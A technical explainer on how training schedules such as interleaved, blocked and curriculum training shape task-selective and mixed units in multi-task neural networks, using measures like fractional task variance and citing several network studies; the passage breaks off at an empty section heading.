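# How training order and curriculum shape the internal representations of multi-task neural networks

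## What are training order and task selectivity, and how are they measured?

A multi-task neural network performs several tasks with one shared set of connections. Training order is the schedule on which the network sees examples of those tasks, which may be shuffled together, presented one task after another, or arranged from easy to hard. Task selectivity mainly describes whether an individual unit carries information during one task or several. Neuroscientists study how training order affects task selectivity because they use these networks as models of the brain, where the prefrontal cortex takes part in many tasks. The link also matters to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, because a unit with one role is easier to understand than a unit with several.

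### One network, two tasks

In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on images of a blurred blob. The blob's centre could be at any of five horizontal and five vertical positions, which makes 25 images. In task A, the network must accept or reject an image based on the blob's horizontal position, and in task B, based on its vertical position. For example, if "right" means accept in task A and "top" means accept in task B, the network should accept a blob at the lower right in task A and reject it in task B.

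The picture alone does not show which task applies, so the network also needs a task cue, an input that identifies the task. Here the cue consisted of two extra input units, one switched on for each task. In other designs, the cue itself can change during training. *Decoding the Enigma* (Sikarwar and Zhang, 2023) trained several architectures jointly on ten working-memory tasks, one of which switches between left-versus-right and top-versus-bottom judgements much like those above. The cue for each task was a learnable list of 14 numbers. Training can make learned cues more or less similar to each other, while fixed on-off cues keep every pair of tasks equally distinct at the input.

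Between input and output lies a layer of 100 hidden units. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not, a rule known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU. For hidden unit i the activity is

h_i = max(0, w_i · x + c_i + b_i)

where x is the picture as a list of 25 pixel values, w_i the unit's weights on those pixels, c_i its weight from whichever cue is on, and b_i a constant. One output unit combines the hidden activities into a number between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly the network accepts the picture.

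Gradient descent trains the network by calculating, after each trial, how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, which measures how badly the network did. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Flesch and colleagues gave each picture a reward between −2 and 2, depending on the position that mattered in the current task, and set the loss to minus the reward times the output. Each step therefore raises the output for pictures with positive rewards and lowers it for pictures with negative rewards.

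Depending on the cue weight c_i, the task cue can switch a unit on or off, which is called gating. For example, if the picture contributes between 0 and 0.8 to a unit's total, and the cue contributes +1 in task A and −1 in task B, the unit's activity ranges from 1 to 1.8 in task A and stays at zero in task B.

How much training changes the hidden layer depends on the size of the initial weights. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) distinguishes two regimes. In the rich regime, which small initial weights produce, the hidden units develop features tailored to the task. In the lazy regime, which larger initial weights produce, the hidden layer largely keeps its random features, and learning happens mainly in the output weights. A training schedule can do little to alter selectivity in a lazy network, so findings about training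 order usually depend on the network being in the rich regime. This is why the blob network started with small weights.

### Training schedules

Interleaved training mixes examples from all tasks at random throughout. In the blob experiment, 5,000 trials of each task were shuffled into one sequence. Blocked training presents one task for a long stretch before the next begins. In the same experiment, 5,000 trials of task A came before 5,000 of task B. The two schedules contain the same amount of each task in a different order, but other settings can also differ. In their baseline network, Flesch and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.2 for interleaved training and 0.03 for blocked training. A strict test of order alone would use the same learning rate for both.

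Blocked training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses the ability to perform an earlier task as it trains on a later one. Flesch and colleagues explain in their review that a network has a finite set of connections, and a configuration that solves task B may not solve task A. During the second block, the loss does not include errors on task A, so gradient descent does nothing to prevent them.

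To measure forgetting, researchers switch learning off and test the network on every task. Overall accuracy can mislead because it may not distinguish guessing from consistently using the wrong task's rule. The two rules agree on eight of the 16 blob pictures that lie off both midlines, so a network that has lost task A and answers it with task B's rule will score 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Researchers can detect this by separately scoring congruent pictures, where both tasks have the same correct answer, and incongruent ones, where the answers differ. A network using task B's rule will get all the congruent pictures right and all the incongruent ones wrong.

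Protected sequential training is blocked training plus a method that preserves earlier tasks. One family of methods estimates which weights mattered most for task A and penalises changes to them while the network learns task B. According to the review, this approach has helped networks learn several image-recognition tasks, or several Atari games, in succession. Another method stores old examples and replays them during later training. Replay overlaps somewhat with interleaved training, since the network rehearses task A during task B's block.

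A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of tasks or examples, often from simple to complex, though many papers also use the word for any training schedule, as in "blocked curriculum" or "interleaved curriculum". Flesch and colleagues give examples from animal training. A mouse first learns to lick a waterspout and later to discriminate a tone, and pigeons struggle to learn "same" versus "different" from random examples but succeed when the training set starts small and grows. For the blob network, a simple-to-complex curriculum could order examples within a task, starting with blobs at the far edges and adding those close to the midline later. It could also order whole tasks, teaching A and B separately before a harder task that needs both positions. These two kinds of ordering may affect hidden units differently.

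### Measuring a single unit

Task variance expresses how much a unit's noise-free response varies across the conditions of one task. For unit i in task A,

TV_i(A) = mean over t of Var_j( r_i(j, t) )

where r_i(j, t) is the unit's response to condition j at time t. The variance runs across conditions at each moment, and the mean then runs across moments. A network without time steps, like the blob network, needs only the variance.

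Suppose a unit's response in task A depends only on the blob's horizontal position and takes the values 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 from left to right. The mean is 1 and four of the five values differ from it by 1, so the task variance is 4/5 = 0.8. If the same unit's response in task B depends more weakly on vertical position, with values 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, its task variance there is 0.2.

Fractional task variance (FTV) compares the two:

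FTV_i(A, B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B))

A task-selective unit is one whose activity carries information in one task and little or none in the others. Fractional task variance (FTV) measures this selectivity for a pair of tasks by dividing the difference between the unit's two task variances by their sum. For example, variances of 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B give an FTV of 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. FTV runs from −1, for a unit that varies only in task B, to +1, for a unit that varies only in task A, so a task-selective unit has an FTV near either end. Neuroscientists devised the measure for a recurrent network (one whose units feed their activity back into the network) that had learned 20 cognitive tasks.

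Although FTV is simple to compute, its values are easy to overinterpret. Variance grows with the square of response size, so the unit above, with an FTV of 0.6, responds only twice as strongly in task A as in task B. FTV is also a ratio, so it doesn't reflect the overall size of the variances. Task variances of 0.0008 and 0.0002 give the same 0.6, and for a silent unit the formula divides zero by zero. Analysts therefore drop units whose total task variance falls below some threshold. This also removes any unit whose activity is always 1 in task A and always 0 in task B, because it has no variance within either task, even though it distinguishes the tasks perfectly.

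FTV also does not show what a unit encodes. A unit can have an FTV of zero if it follows horizontal position in task A and vertical position in task B, as each task requires. It can also have an FTV of zero if it follows horizontal position in both tasks, although that information is useless in task B. Flesch and colleagues used a stricter criterion and counted a unit as task-selective when it responded exclusively to the relevant dimension of one task. Percentages from papers with different criteria are not directly comparable.

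These measures are all correlational. A unit can vary a lot during task A and still contribute nothing to the answer, for instance because its output weight is close to zero. A lesion test addresses this by silencing a unit or group of units and measuring the change in performance on each task. If silencing a group ruins task A but leaves task B intact, the group is necessary for task A in that network. If performance doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the group plays no role, because other units may carry the same information. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, recorded neurons in mice that compared two tones across a delay, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the recorded activity, and then silenced clusters of units in those networks. Depending on the cluster, silencing impaired the processing of the tones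 or memory for them.

### Two meanings of "mixed"

The literature calls units "mixed" in two senses. A unit is mixed across tasks if it carries information in several of them, which puts its FTV in the middle of the scale. A unit is nonlinearly mixed if its response to a combination of variables is not the sum of its responses to each variable alone. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines this second sense statistically, as a significant interaction effect in an analysis of variance. A unit tuned to one variable has pure selectivity, and a unit that adds up the effects of several variables has linear mixed selectivity.

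The terminology is loose. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces "mixed selectivity" to work on prefrontal neurons in a complex cognitive task, where it meant the capacity to encode a combination of variables. The review then uses the term without a qualifier to mean only nonlinear mixed selectivity.

Four hypothetical units show how a unit can be selective in one sense but not the other. The blob is either on the left or on the right, and its vertical position is fixed. The interaction is the right-minus-left difference in task B minus the same difference in task A.

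| Unit responds to | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right | FTV | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position plus task | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position, in task A only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Position, reversed in task B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

A unit that tracks position only in task A is as task-selective as a unit can be, but it is also nonlinearly mixed because its response to position depends on the task. If a unit's response is instead the sum of a position term and a task term, the unit is mixed across tasks with no interaction between the two variables. A report that training made units "more mixed" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of mixing increased.

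Nonlinear mixing is also unavoidable in this setting. Flesch and colleagues point out in their review that two independent category boundaries under a cue have the structure of "exclusive or", which no linear classifier can solve. If every hidden unit added a contribution from the picture to a contribution from the cue, the total reaching the output unit would be a sum of the same form, and switching the cue from A to B would shift it by the same amount for every picture. But a blob at the lower right must go from accept to reject, and a blob at the upper left from reject to accept, and no single shift can do both. Any network of this design that has mastered both tasks must therefore contain nonlinearly mixed units, whatever its schedule. The schedule can still change whether those units serve one task or two.

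It is unclear how common nonlinear mixing is in the brain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. Counts in artificial networks also depend on the definition used. In a recurrent network that judged either colour or motion, *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* classed about 21.6 per cent of units as mixed because they responded to both task rules and sensory stimuli. It also put about 11.3 per cent in a mixed category because they responded to both red and green. Red and green are two values of one variable, so responding to both would not by itself make a unit mixed under the analysis-of-variance definition.

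Interpretability researchers call a neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would instead fire only for one specific visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. For language models, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) breaks a neuron's activations into semantic components and groups these into distinct clusters of meaning, so that a polysemantic neuron receives several explanations rather than one.

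Polysemanticity differs from both senses of "mixed". Being mixed across tasks is the closer of the two, since a unit that follows horizontal position in task A and vertical position in task B has two unrelated meanings. But a unit that signals "accept" in both tasks is also mixed across tasks and has only one meaning, and a neuron can be polysemantic within a single task. Nonlinear mixing is less similar to polysemanticity. The fMRI paper's example is a grandmother cell, which responds to one conjunction of features (such as female, actress and blonde-haired) but to none of them individually. Such a cell is strongly nonlinear but very easy to interpret.

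### Measuring the population

For each picture and cue, the activities of the 100 hidden units are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space. The network's representational geometry is the arrangement of these points, described by the distances and directions between them.

Linear decoding tests whether a weighted sum of activities can recover a variable. The analyst fits a linear classifier, often by logistic regression, to some of the patterns and tests it on others. Fitting a decoder in one situation and testing it in another shows whether the two situations share a code. Osako and colleagues fitted a classifier to the activity of medial prefrontal neurons in mice to decode the identity of the first tone during the first delay, and found that it could also decode the upcoming choice during the second delay. In the blob network, one could fit a decoder for horizontal position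 in task A and test it in task B. Success would show that the information is present in a common format, but not that the network uses it.

A representational similarity matrix records how similar the patterns are for each pair of conditions, though many papers use a dissimilarity matrix, which records distances instead. With two tasks and 25 pictures, there are 50 conditions and 1,225 distinct pairs. Flesch and colleagues compared the matrix from their hidden layer with three templates. In the "grid" template, both positions keep their full layout in both tasks. In the "orthogonal" template, each task keeps only its relevant position, and the two lines are perpendicular. In the "diagonal" template, the patterns collapse onto the line along which both tasks require the same answer. Regression then shows which template fits best, but it can only rank the templates included.

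The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of patterns effectively occupies. The analyst computes the covariance matrix of the unit activities and takes its eigenvalues λ, which are the amounts of variance along its independent directions:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The patterns vary in three directions, but the effective number is two because one direction dominates. Three equal eigenvalues would give exactly 3. The ratio weights directions by variance, not by usefulness. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1, it is about 1.02, yet a decoder could easily read the minor direction if noise is low, and that direction might be the one that separates the tasks.

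### Why rotation separates the two levels

Take two units, u1 and u2. The first varies only in task A and the second only in task B, each with a task variance of 1, so their FTVs are +1 and −1. Now describe the same activity along axes turned through an angle θ:

v1 = u1 cos θ − u2 sin θ
v2 = u1 sin θ + u2 cos θ

In task A only u1 varies, so v1 has a task variance of cos² θ. In task B only u2 varies, so v1 has a task variance of sin² θ. The FTV of v1 is therefore cos² θ − sin² θ = cos 2θ, and the FTV of v2 is −cos 2θ. At 0 degrees, both units are perfectly selective. At 30 degrees, their FTVs are 0.5 and −0.5. At 45 degrees, both FTVs are zero, so the units are completely mixed across tasks.

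Rotation preserves the distances between patterns. For example, patterns at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are about 2.83 apart, and after a 45-degree turn they lie at (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41), still 2.83 apart. Rotation also preserves the eigenvalues, and hence the participation ratio, as well as the accuracy of the best linear decoder. It can change matrices of correlations between patterns, because a correlation subtracts each pattern's average across units, and that average depends on the axes. A population measure that rotation leaves unchanged therefore cannot establish that individual units are selective. The geometry does determine whether every unit could be task-selective on some set of axes, which is possible if and only if the variation in task A and the variation in task B lie in perpendicular directions.

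The choice of units as axes still matters because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. It never outputs a negative number, so a ReLU network could not produce the −1.41 in the rotated pattern. Lesion results also depend on the axes. Silencing u1 removes the information for task A alone, whereas silencing v1 at 45 degrees weakens both tasks. As a control, an analyst can multiply the recorded activity by a random rotation matrix, recompute every FTV, and check whether the real units are more selective than the rotated ones.

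Claims about units and claims about populations thus need separate evidence, and Osako and colleagues gathered both. Using decoders, they found that the population reused the same directions of activity at different moments of the task. That result is equally consistent with randomly mixed neurons and with distinct groups, so they also described each neuron by 16 numbers, its responses to four trial types in four periods. The distribution of neurons in that space differed from a random Gaussian cloud (p < 0.001 in both brain areas). This difference shows that neurons favour some response profiles over others, but not that they divide into groups. The evidence for groups comes from a mixture model, which fitted best with four clusters in the medial prefrontal cortex and three in the posterior parietal cortex.

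## What do units become when all tasks are mixed together in training?

Under interleaved training, units often divide into groups that are each used in a subset of the tasks. These groups tend to correspond to operations that several tasks share, such as holding a stimulus in memory, more than to individual tasks. Whether groups form depends on the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its activity), the size of the initial weights, and probably whether the tasks demand conflicting answers. An experiment on training order therefore needs a baseline network trained with the same settings on interleaved tasks.

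### Twenty tasks in one network

The neuroscientists who devised FTV trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks, most of which come from experiments on animals. The tasks form five families:

- **Go (three tasks).** The network responds in the direction of a stimulus, either at once, on a signal, or after a delay.
- **Anti (three tasks).** The same, but the response goes in the opposite direction.
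- **Decision-making (five tasks).** Two stimuli appear together, and the network responds towards the stronger one.
- **Delayed decision-making (five tasks).** The two stimuli appear one after the other, so the network has to remember the first.
- **Matching (four tasks).** The network responds or holds still depending on whether two successive stimuli match, either exactly or by category.

The network receives stimuli in two modalities, which stand for something like colour and motion, and 20 on-off inputs serve as the task cue. Two of the decision-making tasks, called the context tasks below, pose the same kind of problem as the blob pictures. Both modalities are present, and the cue determines whether the network should judge modality 1 and ignore modality 2 or do the reverse.

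The activities of the units, r, change over time according to

τ dr/dt = −r + f(W_rec r + W_in u + b + noise)

where u is the input, W_rec and W_in are the recurrent and input weights, b is a constant for each unit, and τ is 100 milliseconds. The default activation function f was Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smoothed version of the ReLU.

Training mixed the tasks at random, but each update used a batch of 64 trials from a single task, so the tasks varied between batches and not within them. The two context tasks appeared five times as often as the others. With less practice on them, the network got stuck ignoring the cue and adding up both modalities, which scores about 75 per cent on these tasks. The proportions of tasks in an interleaved schedule can therefore determine which solution the network finds.

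After training, the researchers computed each unit's task variance in each of the 20 tasks and scaled the values so that the largest was 1. They then used k-means clustering to sort units with similar values into a chosen number of clusters. They tried every number from 2 to 30 and kept the one that made units most similar to their own cluster relative to the nearest other cluster. The example network had about 15 clusters.

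To find out what each cluster contributed, the researchers silenced one at a time by setting its outgoing weights to zero and retested all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialised for the anti tasks, and two more for decision-making, one for each modality. Another was selective in both the ordinary and the delayed decision-making tasks, which suggests that the network used the same units to compare stimuli whether or not it had to remember one of them. In a separate analysis by stage of the trial, one cluster was highly selective during the response but not during the stimulus, so it presumably helps produce the response. Most of these roles span more than one task, and one task can use several clusters.

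### How pairs of tasks share units

Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, each with its own distribution of FTVs across units. The researchers informally sorted these distributions into five types by shape.

| Type | Distribution of FTVs | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Peaks at both ends, few units between | Modality 1 decision and anti |
| Inclusive | Strongly skewed to one side | Delayed and ordinary modality 1 decision |
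| Mixed | One broad peak around zero | Modality 1 decision with and without modality 2 as a distractor |
| Disjoint-equal | Peaks at both ends and at zero | The two context tasks |
| Disjoint-mixed | Many units at the ends, the rest spread between | Respond if the categories match, and respond if they differ |

In the inclusive example, every unit that was selective in the ordinary decision task was also selective in the delayed one. This makes sense if the delayed task needs everything the ordinary task needs, plus memory. The disjoint-mixed example fits less well with the idea that units serve shared operations. Its two tasks require the same comparison of categories and differ only in which result calls for a response, yet many units contributed to only one.

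These shapes were consistent across networks, since the distribution in one network closely matched the average over 20. They also reflected the individual units and not just the population as a whole, since randomly rotating the activity clearly changed them.

In the context tasks, for example, group 1 units were active mainly when modality 1 mattered, group 2 units when modality 2 mattered, and the activity of a third, shared group varied equally in both tasks. Silencing group 1 destroyed performance on the first context task and left the other tasks intact. Silencing group 2 did the same for the second context task, while silencing the shared group impaired performance on all the decision-making tasks.

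The network's connections explain this division of labour. Group 1 received strongly tuned input from modality 1, and strong negative weights from the cue for the second context task silenced it during that task. This gating emerged from training rather than being built in. Groups 1 and 2 each excited themselves, inhibited each other, and fed into the shared group, which was critical for the decision. The resulting three-peaked FTV distribution is the baseline for the same researchers' experiment with protected sequential training, where the middle peak dominated.

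The network also had a regular structure at the population level. The researchers represented each task as a point, using its average activity at the end of the stimulus. The step from "go" to "delayed go" had nearly the same direction and length as the step from "anti" to "delayed anti", as if adding memory to a task meant adding a fixed pattern of activity. The network could also perform delayed anti without its own cue when the researchers switched on the cues for anti and delayed go and set the go cue to −1. The same arithmetic failed for the matching tasks, so this kind of composition was only partial. It also doesn't depend on units forming clusters, because rotating the activity space changes what each unit responds to but leaves these steps parallel.

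### The activation function

The researchers trained 256 networks to test how general the clusters were. The networks covered every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of initialising the recurrent weights, four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and four strengths of a penalty on high activity.

The activation function had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80 per cent of networks with Softplus or ReLU formed more than five clusters, while about 80 per cent of networks with Tanh or ReTanh formed two. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1, and ReTanh is the same curve with its negative half set to zero. Architecture, initialisation and the two penalties had smaller effects. Interleaved training therefore does not guarantee specialised units, even in networks that perform all 20 tasks well.

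The procedure could not return fewer than two clusters, even for a network whose units formed no groups, so a count of two does not show that groups existed. The FTVs are more informative. In Tanh networks, their distribution for a pair of tasks typically had a single narrow peak, which means that most units took part in both tasks to a similar degree.

None of the standard recurrent networks with Tanh or ReTanh learned all 20 tasks, so the evidence about these functions comes only from the other architecture, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). In a GRU, extra learned signals control how quickly each unit updates. These signals are different from gating by the task cue.

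It is unclear why the activation function matters so much, and the researchers left the question open. A strong cue could effectively switch off a Tanh unit by pushing it onto the flat part of its curve, where the stimulus would make almost no difference. ReTanh units can fall completely silent, as ReLU units can, yet they rarely formed clusters, so the ability to switch units off does not seem to explain the difference. Softplus and ReLU have no upper limit, while Tanh and ReTanh do. This suggests that saturation is the cause, but it does not explain how saturation has this effect.

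### The size of the initial weights

The sweep varied the pattern of the initial recurrent weights but not their overall size, so we can learn little about rich and lazy learning from the small effect of initialisation it found. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of size directly in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*. They trained networks on the two blob tasks with interleaved trials. The networks had the same layout as the blob network described earlier, except that the output estimated the reward for accepting a picture, and training reduced the squared error of that estimate. The researchers varied the scale of the initial weights into the hidden layer from 0.01 to 3 and trained 30 networks at each setting.

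The size of the initial weights affects which layer learns most, because the gradient for an output weight is proportional to the activity of the hidden unit that feeds it. Large initial weights make hidden activity large, so changes to the output weights can reduce the loss before the hidden layer has changed much. With tiny initial weights, the output layer receives almost no hidden activity, so the weights into the hidden layer have to grow first. They grow in directions that reduce the loss, so the hidden features come to fit the tasks.

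In the lazy networks, at a scale of 3, the pictures kept their grid layout under both cues, since random projections roughly preserve the distances between inputs. The rich networks, at a scale of 0.01, kept the position relevant to each task and compressed the irrelevant one, which left two perpendicular lines. The lazy networks also had structure, but it came from the inputs rather than the tasks. The usual summary, that rich representations are low-dimensional and structured while lazy ones are high-dimensional and unstructured, is therefore a little too strong.

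The difference in dimension was also modest. Six principal components (independent directions, ranked by variance) captured 95 per cent of the variance in rich networks, against nine in lazy ones. The gap was larger when Flesch and colleagues removed components and checked accuracy. Rich networks needed three of their six to perform at ceiling, while lazy networks needed eight of their nine. Rich networks also coped better with noisy inputs, but they learned up to ten times more slowly.

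In the rich networks, up to about 60 per cent of hidden units responded under only one cue, meaning that they were completely silent for every picture in the other task. These units tended to have cue weights of opposite sign, which produces gating. About 35 per cent of the active units responded in both tasks. Their responses matched a compromise rule that ignored the cue and divided the pictures along a diagonal.

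When Flesch and colleagues silenced the units in rich networks that responded in both tasks, performance was not impaired. Silencing the task-specific units reduced accuracy to about 70 per cent, roughly what a single diagonal boundary achieves, and the errors were on incongruent pictures. Silencing the units for just one task impaired performance only on that task. In lazy networks, the kind of unit removed made no substantial difference. These results support the idea that rich networks rely on specialised units to solve the tasks, and that the few task-specific units in lazy networks have no special role.

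Chance seems to play a part in which units specialise. Units that started with strong positive weights from both cues kept them and came to respond in both tasks. Task-specific units had opposite weights from the two cues, and this contrast grew during training. The same unit may therefore have different roles in two networks trained on identical data, so comparisons between schedules should use the proportions of unit types across many networks rather than the roles of individual units.

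Networks with large initial weights can also enter the rich regime if training penalizes the squared size of the weights. Flesch and colleagues found that these networks developed the same kind of representation as networks that started with small weights. Changing the learning rate did not remove the difference between the two regimes. Adding or dropping the weight penalty could therefore change the baseline in a study of training order.

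The answer also depends on the layer. In a deep convolutional network trained on pictures of trees with varying leaves and branches, rich learning produced a grid in the early layers and perpendicular lines in the middle ones. In the deep layers, the two lines were parallel, so trees worth accepting lay in the same direction in both tasks. Under lazy learning, every hidden layer represented the trees the same way regardless of task. An analyst who looked only at the deep layers of the rich network could conclude that the tasks share one code, even though the middle layers separate them.

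### When tasks have no reason to separate

The blob tasks and the context tasks both require different answers to the same stimulus. Turner and Barak studied tasks without this conflict in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*. They gave each task its own input and output channels, with no separate task cue, and made the input and output statistics identical across tasks. The networks used the tanh activation function and received pulses of varying height.

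Each task required a particular kind of attractor, a state or set of states towards which the network's activity settles. For example, a network can use two stable points to remember one of two values, and a closed loop to produce a rhythm. Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on each pair of tasks under two main conditions. In the first, each trial involved one task and the loss excluded the other task's output. In the second, the other output had to stay at zero.

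When the loss ignored the idle output, the two tasks shared an attractor, and a linear classifier could almost never identify from the activity which task the network was performing. Even the activity for a rhythm and for a stable value occupied neighbouring parts of the same region. When the network had to keep the idle output at zero, the attractors separated. Turner and Barak call the tendency to share attractors a "simplicity bias" and conclude that modularity may not arise in recurrent networks without a specific incentive.

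They trace the bias to the order in which attractors form. At first, activity from every input decays to zero. Training on both tasks eventually makes that resting state unstable and creates a first attractor elsewhere. Inputs from either task then push the activity into it. If both tasks' losses can be reduced there, a second attractor isn't needed. In networks trained on two to six memory tasks, the recurrent weights developed only one unstable direction when the loss ignored idle outputs, but the number of unstable directions grew with the number of tasks when idle outputs had to be zero.

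Networks tend to settle on the shared solution, but they don't need it to perform the tasks. When Turner and Barak took networks that had already separated the tasks and continued training them with the idle output ignored, the tasks stayed separate, even with added noise. A network's earlier training can therefore determine which of two adequate solutions it keeps.

This result is hard to compare with the clusters in the 20-task network because the two studies differ in several ways. Turner and Barak used Tanh units, which rarely formed clusters in the 256-network sweep either. They measured whether population activity was separable, not whether single units were selective. Their tasks also never required two responses to the same input, whereas a network that shares everything between the two context tasks will get some trials wrong. The simplest explanation is that joint training separates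 tasks where sharing would cause errors and otherwise reuses existing representations. A proper test would vary task conflict and activation function independently.

Two other groups also found reuse. Turner and Barak report that Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo analysed networks trained on many cognitive tasks and found "dynamical motifs" that recur across them, such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations. A motif describes how activity moves through the population, so two tasks can share one whether or not their units form clusters. W. Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi trained feedforward networks to apply many random classifications to the same input. According to Turner and Barak, this disentangled the representation, meaning that the variables behind the input came to vary along separate directions. This result also describes the geometry of the representation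 and doesn't establish whether single units are selective.

### Five economic choices

A more recent study found networks that combine a shared core with specialised groups of units. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 recurrent networks of 256 ReLU units on five tasks at once. The standard task was a choice between quantities of two goods. The risky task added probabilities, the bundles task offered combinations of goods, the ternary task offered three goods, and the sequential task presented two goods one after the other.

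The training was closer to an animal's than in the other studies. The networks learned by trial and error from rewards, and each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, in a ratio of four to one. All input weights were positive, so a task cue could silence a unit only through the inhibitory units, whereas in the 20-task network it could inhibit a unit directly.

Battista and colleagues clustered the units by how much their activity varied in each task, and found three main clusters among both excitatory and inhibitory units. One was active in all five tasks, one was specialised for the ternary task, and one for the sequential task. Silencing the shared cluster severely impaired performance on all five tasks, while silencing either specialised cluster mainly impaired the corresponding task. The distributions of variance differences between tasks included both inclusive and disjoint types,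 as in the 20-task network.

The standard, risky and bundles tasks did not have their own clusters of units. While the cue was on, activity in these three tasks and the ternary task lay along largely the same directions, while activity in the sequential task lay along nearly perpendicular ones. The participation ratio was about 2 for choices between two options and about 3 for the ternary task, so a third option added roughly one dimension. Specialised units appeared where a task needed something the others did not, either a third competitor or a memory of the first offer, but a different cue alone did not produce them.

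Spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, may divide in a similar way. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023), in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, trained such networks on 12 tasks modelled on cognitive experiments and describe the solution in terms of specialised and mixed-selective clusters.

Battista and colleagues also trained separate networks on one task each and tested them on the others without further training. Networks trained only on the ternary task performed the standard and risky tasks with high accuracy, while networks trained only on the standard task failed badly at the sequential one. Some of the sharing in the jointly trained networks may therefore reflect overlap between the tasks, because a circuit that can choose among three risky offers can already choose between two.

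## What happens to units when tasks are learned in blocks and nothing guards the old ones?

When a network learns conflicting tasks in blocks and nothing protects the earlier ones, task-selective units can disappear, mainly because the network has lost the earlier task. Its units then serve the latest task regardless of the cue, rather than serving both. How much the network forgets depends on how the tasks are related and whether they share an output.

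### The blob tasks in blocks

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained plain blob networks on interleaved and blocked schedules, using 50 random initialisations, and tested them on both tasks. The interleaved networks performed both tasks perfectly. The blocked networks learned task A, then lost it while learning task B. When cued for task A, they divided the pictures along task B's boundary.

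The hidden layers differed in the same way. Interleaved training produced the two perpendicular lines seen in the rich networks described earlier. After blocked training, the patterns for task A matched those for task B. About 20 per cent of hidden units were task-selective after interleaved training, and none were after blocked training.

This count uses the group's strict criterion, which requires a unit to follow only the relevant position in one task and give zero output in the other. One sentence in the results describes these units as active in the other task, but this contradicts the definition in the methods and is probably a slip. The strict criterion may partly explain why the figure is so far below the roughly 60 per cent in the group's earlier blob study, which counted any unit that responded under only one cue.

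The lower learning rate in the blocked condition is unlikely to have caused the forgetting, since smaller steps should overwrite old weights more slowly. The forgetting also didn't require long blocks. When Flesch and colleagues cut training to 200 trials per task and adjusted the learning rates, the blocked networks still did far worse and still made most of their errors on incongruent pictures. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the initial weights, giving a standard deviation of 0.001 in one place and a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) in another. Both are small, but the standard deviations differ a hundredfold, so a replication should try both.

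### How interleaving builds a gate

The cue weights explain the difference between the schedules. Let c_A and c_B be a hidden unit's weights from the two cues, v its output weight, R the reward for accepting the picture, y the network's output and ε the learning rate. With the loss used in this experiment, gradient descent changes a cue weight after each trial by

Δc = ε · R · y(1 − y) · v

if that cue is on and the unit is active, and by zero otherwise. The factor y(1 − y) is largest when the output is 0.5 and shrinks as the output approaches 0 or 1.

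Suppose a unit receives +1 from pictures on the right and −1 from pictures on the left. Its cue weights and bias are zero and its output weight is 1, so it responds to the right and is silent on the left. Suppose also that the other units add 1 to the output unit's total for upper pictures and subtract 1 for lower ones, under either cue. As before, "right" means accept in task A and "top" means accept in task B. To keep the numbers simple, all rewards are +1 or −1. Only the two pictures that activate the unit matter:

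| Picture | Output total | y | y(1 − y) | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | +1 | +1 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | +1 | −1 |

With a learning rate of 0.2, showing each picture once under each cue changes the cue weights by

Δc_A = 0.2 × (0.105 + 0.250) = +0.071
Δc_B = 0.2 × (0.105 − 0.250) = −0.029

One cue weight rises and the other, c_B, falls. In task B, the unit's response helps little with the upper right picture, which the network already accepts, and it keeps the output near the boundary between accept and reject for the lower right picture, which the network should reject. The push on c_B stays downward as the response shrinks, and is still −0.017 at half the original response. If the unit's other weights stay fixed, c_B eventually reaches −1. The unit is then gated, meaning that it responds to no pictures in task B but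 remains active in task A.

The unit's other weights also change, and these changes can make it shared instead. Both tasks push on the bias, for a net +0.042, so the bias cannot separate them. They also push on the weights from the picture. These pushes are in the same direction for the upper right picture and cancel for the lower right one, so the unit's preference drifts towards the corner where the tasks agree. If this drift outweighs gating, the unit will follow the diagonal compromise rule described in the previous section. That would fit the earlier study by Flesch and colleagues, in which units that began with strong positive weights from both cues ended up shared.

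### What blocks do to the cue weights

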